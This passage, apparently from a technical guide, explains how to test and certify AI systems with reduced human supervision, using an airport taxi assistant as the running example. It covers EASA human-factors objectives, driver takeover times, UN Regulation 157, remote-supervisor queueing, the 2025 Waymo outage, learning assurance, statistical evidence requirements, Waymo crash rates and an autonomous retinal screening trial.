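The tests described so far suit a person who is meant to watch the whole time, but many designs don't require that. A virtual co-pilot may take over a task for a while and hand it back, a car may drive itself until the driver has to take over, and version C of the taxi assistant calls its remote supervisor only when something has gone wrong. For these designs the applicant has to show how the person gets back into the task, how long that takes and what happens in the meantime.

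### Teams that reallocate tasks as they work

EASA's Level 2B covers systems that share a goal with a person and can change the division of tasks during operation. Compared with today's cockpits and control rooms, EASA expects the interaction between person and system to stay the same at Level 1A, change moderately at 1B and 2A, change a lot at 2B and change most at 3A. The person and system communicate less at 3A than at 2B, but the person's whole job has to be redesigned around occasional intervention.

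The first of EASA's objectives for Level 2B, HF-01, requires the system to build its own picture of the situation. EASA calls this a situation representation to avoid attributing awareness to a machine. It must cover the environment, the state of the system and the state of the end user, and support predictions about the near future. A 2B taxi assistant would need to represent the clearance, the obstacles, its own braking and whether the pilot is busy with a checklist.

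Under HF-02, the system uses this picture to reinforce the pilot's awareness with information that fits the phase of operation and the pilot's current task. Under HF-04, the system must ask the pilot to check decisions that procedures require a second person to validate. Most of the remaining objectives concern disagreement, failure and language. EASA describes the capabilities and leaves the trials largely to the applicant, who might test them as follows.

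| Objective | What the system must be able to do | A possible test on the taxi assistant |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05, HF-08 | Propose a better plan, support it with reasons and act on a refusal | Plant good and bad proposals and count how many of each the pilots reject |
| HF-06 | Diagnose a failure and share its cause, the remedy and the consequences | Block a camera, then ask the pilot what the assistant can no longer do |
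| HF-07 | Detect a poor decision under time pressure, alert the pilot and help | Set up a likely wrong turn and count correct, late and false alerts |
| HF-09 | Change the task allocation, or accept a change | Pass braking back and forth, then ask the pilot who has it |
| HF-10 to HF-13 | Acknowledge spoken requests, and detect and repair misunderstandings | Use similar taxiway names in cockpit noise and time the correction |

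HF-07 is the hardest of these to test because someone has to define a poor decision. EASA points out that a decision can be judged only against the information and goals the person had at the time. An applicant could ask experienced pilots to rate a set of decisions before the trials begin, without telling them how each one turned out.

Ordinary speech lets the pilot and the system ask each other for clarification, but it leaves more room for misinterpretation. A fixed syntax like that of air traffic radio makes errors easier to spot, but pilots have to remember the commands. If a design uses ordinary speech, EASA's objectives call for the system to keep quiet when the pilot is talking to someone else (HF-14) and for the pilot to be able to switch speech off (HF-21). EASA also warns that a human-sounding voice can lead people to overestimate what the system can do, so HF-15 requires the system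 to provide information about its limits.

### Measuring shared awareness

Under HF-03, the person and system should have shared situation awareness, a common understanding that they build by exchanging information. In a simulator, the best-known way to measure a person's awareness is to freeze the session at an unannounced moment, blank the displays and ask questions. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, developed this approach in the 1980s as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. For the taxi assistant, testers might ask where the nearest obstacle is, which taxiway the controller has cleared and who currently controls the brakes. They can compare the pilot's answers with the simulation's actual state and the assistant's log at that moment.

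Testers need both comparisons because agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the pilot is right 90% of the time about whether the taxiway ahead is clear, and the assistant is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 86% of cases. Under HF-03, the system should also be able to change its picture when the end user requests it. If the pilot changed the assistant's answer every time they disagreed, agreement would rise to 100%, but the assistant's accuracy would fall to the pilot's 90%. An applicant who reported only agreement would make this look like an improvement.

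The independent view also makes a cross-check useful. A safer design would accept the pilot's correction but keep displaying any sensor reading that contradicts it.

Freezing the session interrupts the task, and after the first freeze pilots know what the testers will ask about. Testers can instead have a simulated controller ask the question over the radio while the aircraft keeps moving, and time the answer. This disturbs the session less but yields fewer answers. With either method, testers should ask most often about who controls the brakes. Even if the pilot and the assistant have both located a tow bar correctly, the aircraft can still hit it if the pilot believes the assistant is braking when it has handed braking back.

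### From request to stable control

In a car at SAE Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. A handover starts when the system meets a situation outside its operational design domain and issues a request. The driver then stops any other activity, looks at the road, works out what is happening and begins to steer or brake.

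Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time until the driver's hands return to the wheel is less informative because it hardly changes between easy and hard situations. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the system reaches its limit. The buffer is the part of the budget left after the first input, which the driver needs to get the car under stable control.

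Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 520 results with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over to real cars. Dense traffic lengthens takeover time. In one experiment with young drivers, the average rose from 2.6 seconds in light traffic to 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Mentally demanding side tasks also tend to lengthen it, although a phone conversation made little difference in that experiment. Evidence on whether age affects takeover time is mixed.

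Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In a study with several time budgets, they took about 2.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds and about 3.5 seconds when they had 11. Measured takeover time therefore depends partly on the budget the test sets. A trial with a short budget will produce fast averages, but the drivers may be reacting before they understand the situation. If the request comes very early, they may treat it as a false alarm.

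Drivers can take over quickly but badly, so testers also measure the quality of the takeover. Common measures include the hardest braking, the car's position in its lane and the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time the car would have taken to hit the obstacle, at any point in the takeover, had both kept their speed. Cao, Zhou and colleagues found no standard set of measures in the literature, which makes results hard to combine. The choice of measures can also change whether a takeover is judged good. Some researchers score a long minimum time to collision as a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. An applicant should fix the measures and the pass marks before the trial.

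On real roads, danger can grow after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, where drivers usually take over without being asked. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

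This does not show that the handover caused the loss of margin, because the researchers selected cases in which the gap was closing, and a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The drivers were also using or recording with openpilot, an add-on driving system that probably attracts enthusiasts. The result is still a good reason to continue a test past the first input. For version B of the taxi assistant, testers should keep recording until the aircraft has stopped or is steady on the centreline.

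### The slow tail

A mean takeover time does not show how many people will be too late. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. The meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds reveals even less about slow drivers, because each of its data points is the mean of a group. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used these data to train a prediction model. The researchers dropped one group as an outlier because its mean was 19.79 seconds and no other exceeded 8.7. That is defensible when modelling typical behaviour, but a certifying authority would want to know what happened in that group.

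In simulations, drivers under no time pressure needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). In the underlying study, *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers with a secondary task took longer and their takeover times varied more.

Variation in takeover times can matter more than the mean. Liang and colleagues list means and standard deviations for many groups of drivers. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed times.

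| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Young drivers, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Older drivers, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.3 s | 1.8 s | 8.3% | 1.2% |

The first two groups have almost the same mean, but about twenty times as many drivers in the second would need more than 10 seconds. The readers had no reason to hurry, so some of them might have been faster in an emergency. The exact shares also depend on the assumed distribution, so they are not a sound basis for approval. An applicant has to measure the share of late responses directly, which takes many participants. As with pilots' miss rates, testing 300 people with no late response would only just show that fewer than 1% are late.

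Testers also have to count the people who don't respond before the trial ends. If the time budget is 7 seconds and a driver would have needed 12, the trial ends in a collision or a stop and produces no takeover time. Leaving that driver out of the average makes takeovers look faster than they are.

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, and Liang and colleagues report recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. They favour an adaptive budget, where the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current traffic and adds a buffer. This accounts for variation between drivers and traffic conditions, but it also gives the applicant another component to certify. If the car underestimates how long a drowsy driver needs, it will request a takeover too late in the case where time matters most.

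### The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how a regulator can make takeover part of vehicle approval. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. It has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

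The system has to detect every situation in which it needs to return control and then issue a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a lost load, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.

The car keeps driving after it issues a takeover demand, and any film on its own screen stops at once. The demand must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a standstill. The manoeuvre can start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. To end the demand, the driver must be holding the wheel and either override the system or be attending to the driving, for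 example by looking at the road or the mirrors.

A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. For a planned exit, the system therefore has to issue its demand more than half a kilometre before the exit, unless the car slows down during the transition.

The regulation requires the system, while active, to manage all situations, including failures, rather than relying on an average driver. A driver who takes 20 seconds to respond should therefore end up in a stationary car rather than a collision. Slow responses still matter because they determine how often cars stop in traffic. If 0.8% of drivers took longer than 10 seconds, a million takeover demands would lead to about 8,000 such stops, each a hazard to the cars behind.

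The car also has to check that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. Otherwise, the driver counts as available if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have indicated it within the last 30 seconds. These checks establish that someone is awake and in the seat, but give little indication of whether they would need 3 seconds or 12 to take over.

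Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, but emergency braking must stay on. The braking requirement is sensible because margins often narrowed after handover on real roads.

### Advice, supervision and remote driving

In version C nobody is on board to take over, and the person who helps is in a control room. "Remote operation" covers several jobs. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that robotaxi companies use remote access in varying degrees to monitor and control vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has agents who advise the car by answering queries it sends in particular situations, but the car still does the driving. A supervisor monitors the operation or responds to alerts, and can order a stop or a restart. A remote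 driver steers and brakes over the link.

Each job needs different evidence. For remote driving, the applicant would need to test steering and braking with the communication delay present, because it adds to the driver's own reaction time. Suppose video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the control room and a command takes 0.2 seconds to return. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels almost 8 metres in that half-second. As with takeover, measuring the average delay is not enough. If the delay occasionally reaches 5 seconds, the aircraft travels 77 metres in that time, so the system needs a rule for what to do whenever the delay exceeds a limit.

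A half-second delay hardly matters to an adviser, but outdated information does. If a supervisor approves a runway crossing from a picture that is 40 seconds old, a tug may have since moved into the aircraft's path. The aircraft therefore has to check the route again after it receives the approval and before it moves.

### One supervisor and twenty aircraft

How many aircraft one person can oversee depends on how often the aircraft need help, how long each case takes and how long an aircraft may wait. Suppose one supervisor oversees 20 aircraft running version C. Each aircraft raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes two minutes to handle. The supervisor receives 10 alerts an hour, which is 20 minutes of work, and is busy a third of the time, which looks like a comfortable workload.

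Alerts arrive at random, though, so some come while the supervisor is dealing with another. The simplest model from queueing theory assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary widely around their average. Let λ be the number of alerts per minute, μ the number the supervisor can handle per minute and ρ = λ/μ the share of time the supervisor is busy. The probability that an alert waits longer than *t* minutes is

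*P* = ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

With λ = 1/6, μ = 1/2 and ρ = 1/3, the probability *P* that an alert waits more than one minute is about 24%. If the applicant wanted no more than 10% of alerts to wait that long, one supervisor could oversee at most nine aircraft.

| Alerts compared with normal | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Alerts waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33% | 1 minute | 24% |
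| 2 times | 67% | 4 minutes | 56% |
| 2.5 times | 83% | 10 minutes | 77% |
| 4 times | More work than time | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

When alerts quadruple, 80 minutes of work arrive every hour and the queue grows by about 10 alerts an hour. In practice the queue can't exceed the size of the fleet, because an aircraft already stopped and waiting raises no new alerts. A version of the model that allows for this gives a steady state with about 6 of the 20 aircraft stationary at any moment and a wait of about 10 minutes. These figures are too optimistic if one cause affects every aircraft at once. If fog stopped all 20 in the same minute, the last one would wait 38 minutes for the supervisor.

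Sharing work between supervisors helps on ordinary days. If two people jointly oversee 40 aircraft, each is still busy a third of the time, but only 9% of alerts wait more than a minute, because both are rarely occupied at once. A limit on the number of aircraft per supervisor is therefore a crude rule for an approval, since it ignores whether supervisors share work. Sharing helps less when alerts quadruple for the whole fleet, because two people then receive 160 minutes of work every hour. They could keep up only with fewer than 15 aircraft each.

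The two-minute response time also needs evidence, since a supervisor who has had a quiet hour may respond more slowly than one who has just handled a similar case. An applicant should time supervisors in a simulator, with unannounced alerts at realistic intervals, and include the slowest responses in the model.

### The San Francisco power cut

San Francisco had a surge of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025. A power failure affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage created "a concentrated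 spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025) reported that the company paused its service on Saturday night and had restored it by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

The case supports the mechanism in the queueing model, in which one cause produces many alerts at once and a team that normally copes falls behind. It doesn't confirm the model's numbers, because the 7,000 figure counts successful crossings, not requests. As an illustration, if one crossing in 20 raised a request and each request took a minute, there would be 350 minutes of work. One person could just finish that in a six-hour shift if the requests came evenly, but it would take six people if they all came within an hour.

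The queue also delayed people outside the company. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. At least three of its vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but endanger someone else, so an applicant for version C can't treat waiting time as only an inconvenience. An airport's fire crews would need a line to the control room staffed separately from the alert queue, and a way to move a stopped aircraft themselves.

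Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If so, tests of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem. Finding it would have required asking what would happen when hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same evening.

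According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could depend on moving particular cars first. The queueing model leaves this out. A supervisor who handled alerts in order of arrival would then waste time on cars that were blocked in. The same could happen on a taxiway, where the aircraft at the front of a line has to move before any behind it. Version C's supervisor would need a map of the whole fleet as well as a list of alerts.

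Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company would strengthen its software to handle outages better. If cars request fewer confirmations, the next surge in requests will be smaller. But each confirmation removed was also a human check on the car's judgement, so tests of the car must then show that it can cross a dark junction safely. Missy Cummings of George Mason University draws a different lesson in the Insurance Journal report, that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

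For version C, such a rule could require a surge test. The applicant would stop all 20 simulated aircraft at once, with some blocking others and one on a fire engine's route. Testers would record how long each aircraft waited and whether the supervisors dealt with the fire engine's route first. They would also count the unsafe restarts the supervisors approved as the queue grew, because a supervisor with 19 aircraft waiting has a strong incentive to approve the next request without looking closely.

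## Showing that the AI system is safe when nobody is watching it

In version C, the remote supervisor can't catch an obstacle that the detector misses. The applicant therefore has to show that the system detects obstacles well enough everywhere in its operational design domain (ODD), that it detects when it has left the domain or developed a fault, and that it can then bring the aircraft to a safe state without help.

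Much of the evidence for good detection comes from learning assurance, which supervised systems also need. EASA wrote its current objectives for Levels 1 and 2, so versions A and B would have to meet them.

Errors in that evidence do more harm when there is no pilot. Suppose the tests show that the detector misses 1% of obstacles, but it really misses 2%. If the pilot in version A overlooks 30% of what the detector misses, the team misses 6 obstacles per million taxi movements instead of 3. Version C, which has no pilot, misses 20 instead of 10.

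### Learning assurance from the data to the aircraft

The applicant starts by specifying, under objective DA-04, how accurate the data must be, where they come from, how people label them and how well they cover the ODD. For the taxi assistant, one requirement might be that labellers mark every tow bar longer than two metres, including those half hidden behind a tug.

To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the examples in each. The earlier test plan had four kinds each of light, surface, obstacle and place, giving 256 boxes. A million images from ordinary taxiing could include none of a person on a puddled runway crossing at night. The applicant can fill that box with staged or synthetic images.

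Adding data for rare conditions makes the dataset more complete but less representative, because its mix of conditions no longer matches real traffic. Standard statistical tests can compare the data with real operations on simple parameters such as brightness or time of day. They work less well for image content, because nobody can list every background a camera might see.

Under DM-06, the applicant then splits the data into three sets. Engineers fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions, and keep the test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two. This is a weak condition for video, because a camera taking 30 images a second records 300 images of the same cart in ten seconds, and a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. Splitting the data by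 airport or by day avoids this. If the model fails the final check and the engineers use the results to improve it, they may need a new test set.

The applicant also has to estimate how much worse the model will do on new data than on the data it learned from. This difference is called the generalisation gap, and under LM-04 the applicant has to give a numerical bound on it. Statistical learning theory provides one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

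gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern the model family can fit. If *d* is a million, which is modest for a neural network, and the applicant has 10 million independent examples, the bound is about 55 percentage points. That is too loose to be useful for a detector that should miss fewer than one obstacle in a hundred. Shrinking the bound to 0.2 points would take about four trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. It instead accepts bounds derived from testing, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set.

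An AI system that performs well on average can still fail when its inputs change slightly or conditions are unusual. For LM-12, testers make small input changes of the kind expected in service, such as sensor noise, and check that the output stays steady throughout the ODD. For LM-13, they test adverse conditions, inputs from outside the ODD and images altered on purpose to cause errors. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, may help, but they currently work only for small regions around particular inputs. EASA also expects the performance tests to cover every pair of ODD parameters, much like the 16-test plan for version B.

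Finally, engineers convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its numbers with less precision. They have to confirm that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model (IMP-08 to IMP-10). They then test it on the target hardware, first without and then with the real sensors connected (IMP-11). Even if the converted model gives the same answers as the original, it is worse if it gives them later. At 30 knots, an extra 0.2 seconds per image adds about three metres to the stopping distance.

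Tests on a fixed model would mean little if the model kept changing in service, and EASA doesn't currently accept systems that learn during operation. Developers also choose their own tools and methods here, as Werner and colleagues note, so two applicants could meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

### A thousand encounters without a miss

Based on the earlier comparison of the three versions, version C must miss no more than 0.3% of obstacles to match version A. The confidence formula used for pilots also applies to machines, and it simplifies to the rule of three when the number of trials *n* is large.

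If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

If the system meets n obstacles without missing one, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.3% therefore takes 1,000 encounters without a miss. One taxi movement in 1,000 meets an obstacle, so an applicant who waited for obstacles to appear would need about a million movements. A hundred aircraft, each taxiing ten times a day, would take 2.7 years to make that many.

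A system that only just meets the target would almost certainly fail this test. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss. Allowing a few misses makes the test longer, but good systems are more likely to pass it.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show 0.3% | Taxi movements, if testers wait for obstacles | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
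|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 1.6 million | 53% |
| 2 | 2,100 | 2.1 million | 65% |
| 4 | 3,050 | 3.1 million | 81% |

The applicant has to choose the row before testing starts. If they plan for no misses, see one and then extend the test until the result is good enough to pass, a system that doesn't meet the target has more than a 5% chance of passing.

Road safety researchers met the same problem with much rarer events. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

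An overall rate can also hide poor performance in low sun on wet ground, which made up 5% of movements in the earlier example. The unaided pilot misses 2% of obstacles in those conditions. Showing that the detector misses fewer requires 150 encounters in those conditions without a miss, and it would take three million ordinary movements to produce that many.

If one in 100 obstacles on the taxiway is a person, and hitting a person counts as a hazardous failure, the FAA's limit allows the system to miss about 0.5% of the people it encounters. Showing that the system meets this limit takes 600 encounters with people, which would occur naturally in about 60 million movements.

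### Staged encounters and simulators

Instead of waiting for obstacles to appear, testers can put a cart or a dummy in front of the aircraft on a closed taxiway. At ten minutes per run, 1,000 runs take about 170 hours. But the 3/*n* rule still requires those 1,000 encounters to be independent. Driving past the same yellow cart 1,000 times on a sunny morning shows only that the detector can see that cart in those conditions. Testers should vary the obstacles, places and light, then weight the results by how common each condition is in real traffic.

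Simulation can cover more varied situations than road testing, at less cost. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), who work for Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's driving software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it. It avoided 82% when it replaced the other driver, and most of the rest were less severe. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

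This is useful evidence that the software avoids many human mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it avoids new ones, because a library of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle easily and software doesn't. For example, accident files wouldn't include a scenario that reveals a detector mistaking a dark tow bar for a taxiway marking. Developers can look for such situations by searching the simulator for failures or by collecting odd cases from supervised operation.

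An assessor also needs a reason to believe the simulator. The United Nations' guidelines for validating automated driving ask about its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. In practice, the most direct check is to run the same encounters on the track and in the simulator and compare the results. The real miss rate can't exceed the sum of two quantities:

simulated miss rate + share of encounters where the simulated system passes and the real one fails

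Suppose an AI system misses 0.1% of a million simulated encounters. Its real miss rate is at most that rate plus the rate at which it passes an encounter in simulation but fails it in reality. To show that the real miss rate is below 0.3%, the applicant must show that the second rate is below 0.2%. By the rule of three, that takes 1,500 encounters run both in simulation and in reality without such a disagreement. Showing 0.3% directly would take only 1,000 real encounters, so simulated encounters can't replace real ones if the applicant compares only passes and failures.

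Comparing distances gives more information per run. Suppose that in 200 paired runs, the simulator predicted to within 8 metres how far away the detector would first report the obstacle. If it also predicts that in light haze the detector reports every obstacle at least 40 metres earlier than necessary, a real miss would require an error five times as large as any the testers saw. This argument is reasonable when performance fades gradually, as it does in haze, but it fails if a reflection can make the detector lose an obstacle all at once. The applicant should therefore use most of the real tests for glare, reflections and other conditions that are hard to simulate. EASA similarly says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the edge of the operating limits.

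### Stopping without help

In EASA's landing-guidance example, the applicants concluded that they needed no extra layer of protection. A pilot takes over when their system switches itself off. Version C has no pilot to take over, so its fallback has to work when the camera, the computer or the detector has just failed.

To limit the danger, the aircraft should always move slowly enough to stop within the distance its camera has already shown to be clear. At 30 knots it needs about 60 metres to stop on a dry surface and 100 metres on a wet one. If the camera fails, the aircraft can brake without it over ground that was clear a moment ago. A vehicle could still drive into that space, so a separate sensor, such as the backup radar described earlier, should stay on during the stop.

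Testers can check the fallback by deliberately causing faults, such as covering the lens or cutting power to a computer at random moments, including halfway across a runway. They should also freeze the camera image, because a monitor that checks only brightness and sharpness would not detect a frozen picture of an empty taxiway.

The fallback may operate far more often than it's needed. Per million movements, the ODD monitor in the earlier example caught 4,500 real exits and raised 19,900 false alarms, so version C would stop itself 24,400 times. If one stop in 10,000 left the aircraft on an active runway, that would happen about 2.4 times per million movements.

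The benefit could be smaller. Without the monitor, 5,000 movements per million would continue outside the ODD, and they would meet about five obstacles. If the detector missed 20% of obstacles there, it would miss one. The monitor would therefore prevent about 0.9 missed obstacles while causing 2.4 blocked runways. Leaving the ODD can cause other harm, such as steering off the taxiway, but these figures favor a gentler response than an immediate stop. The aircraft could slow to walking pace and continue to the next holding point as long as its second sensor still works.

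The applicant then has to prove that the fallback is reliable. Showing that fewer than one stop in 10,000 ends in a dangerous place takes 30,000 stops with no dangerous ones. That is too many for a test track, so most of the argument would have to rest on the design, for example a rule that no aircraft enters a runway until its systems have passed a check.

### The crash record of driverless cars

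Waymo's robotaxis have the largest published record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
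| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The intervals matter most in the first row. The published figures imply about three Waymo crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the counts are about 180 and 1,020, and the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

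Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three places because it has had none there. By the rule of three, the true rate in each place could still be as high as about three divided by the number of miles driven there, at 95% confidence.

| City | Miles driven | Human benchmark per million miles | Highest plausible Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
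| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The result is convincing in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

Earlier results had the same weakness. For 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 2.80. That rate is based on about three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 1.23. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is higher but lies inside that interval, so the two figures don't show that the cars got worse. The cities and the benchmark also changed between the two. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025)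 covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported the study's estimate as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

Waymo's employees did these studies, but a peer-reviewed journal published them, and other researchers can download the crash lists and mileage. The result depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the arithmetic. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

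The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for judging whether a city's streets become safer when robotaxis replace average drivers. A regulator might reasonably expect more of a machine, and in some of its other research Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

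The figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two other cars collide without touching it, the crash doesn't count, because police data wouldn't list an untouched car either. The rates don't include harm without a crash, such as when stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance in San Francisco.

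The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the published totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit.

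Waymo's mileage has nearly reached the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that doesn't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure assumes no deaths over those miles, while Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's miles also come from many software versions but are analysed as if one unchanging driver had driven them. The cars could ask remote staff for advice, so the miles are not evidence about a system with no human help.

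Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and uses the crash record as a later check. Version C's service record could likewise support approval for a second airport, but the first approval has to rest on learning assurance, staged encounters and tests of the fallback.

### Diagnosis without a clinician

Trials of autonomous diagnostic software can establish more before approval, because the condition is common among the people tested. The standard example is the retinal program that the US authorised in 2018, then called IDx-DR. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff et al., 2018, *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*). Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after about four hours of training, and the program decided whether each patient had more than mild diabetic retinopathy.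 An independent reading centre determined the correct answers from better images and retinal scans.

Among the 819 patients with complete data, the program detected 87.2% of those with the disease (95% interval 82% to 91%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. Both results beat their targets, but the interval for the detection rate extends below 85%, so the true rate could still be below the target.

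In the reader studies described earlier, the doctor gives the final answer. In this trial the program's answer was final, so the researchers compared it directly with the truth. They also had to test every step before the program receives an image. A skilled photographer would have taken better pictures than a clinic's own staff, and the measured accuracy might not have applied to ordinary clinics.

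The program also needed a fallback. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients and could reject images too poor to judge. Patients whose images are rejected can go to an eye specialist, which is a safe outcome if they attend. A missed case is harder to correct. Annual screening offers another chance to catch it. The program would miss the same patient two years in a row less than 2% of the time if its errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because whatever hid the disease in the first photograph may hide it in the next.

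More recent evidence comes from a Google program in routine use, which had screened more than 600,000 people at 45 sites. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025), specialists regraded the photographs of about 4,500 of these people. The program had detected 97% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96% of patients without severe disease. These figures aren't comparable with the 87.2% in the American trial, because severe disease is easier to see. The study tested the program on photographs from ordinary clinics, years after its developers had trained it.

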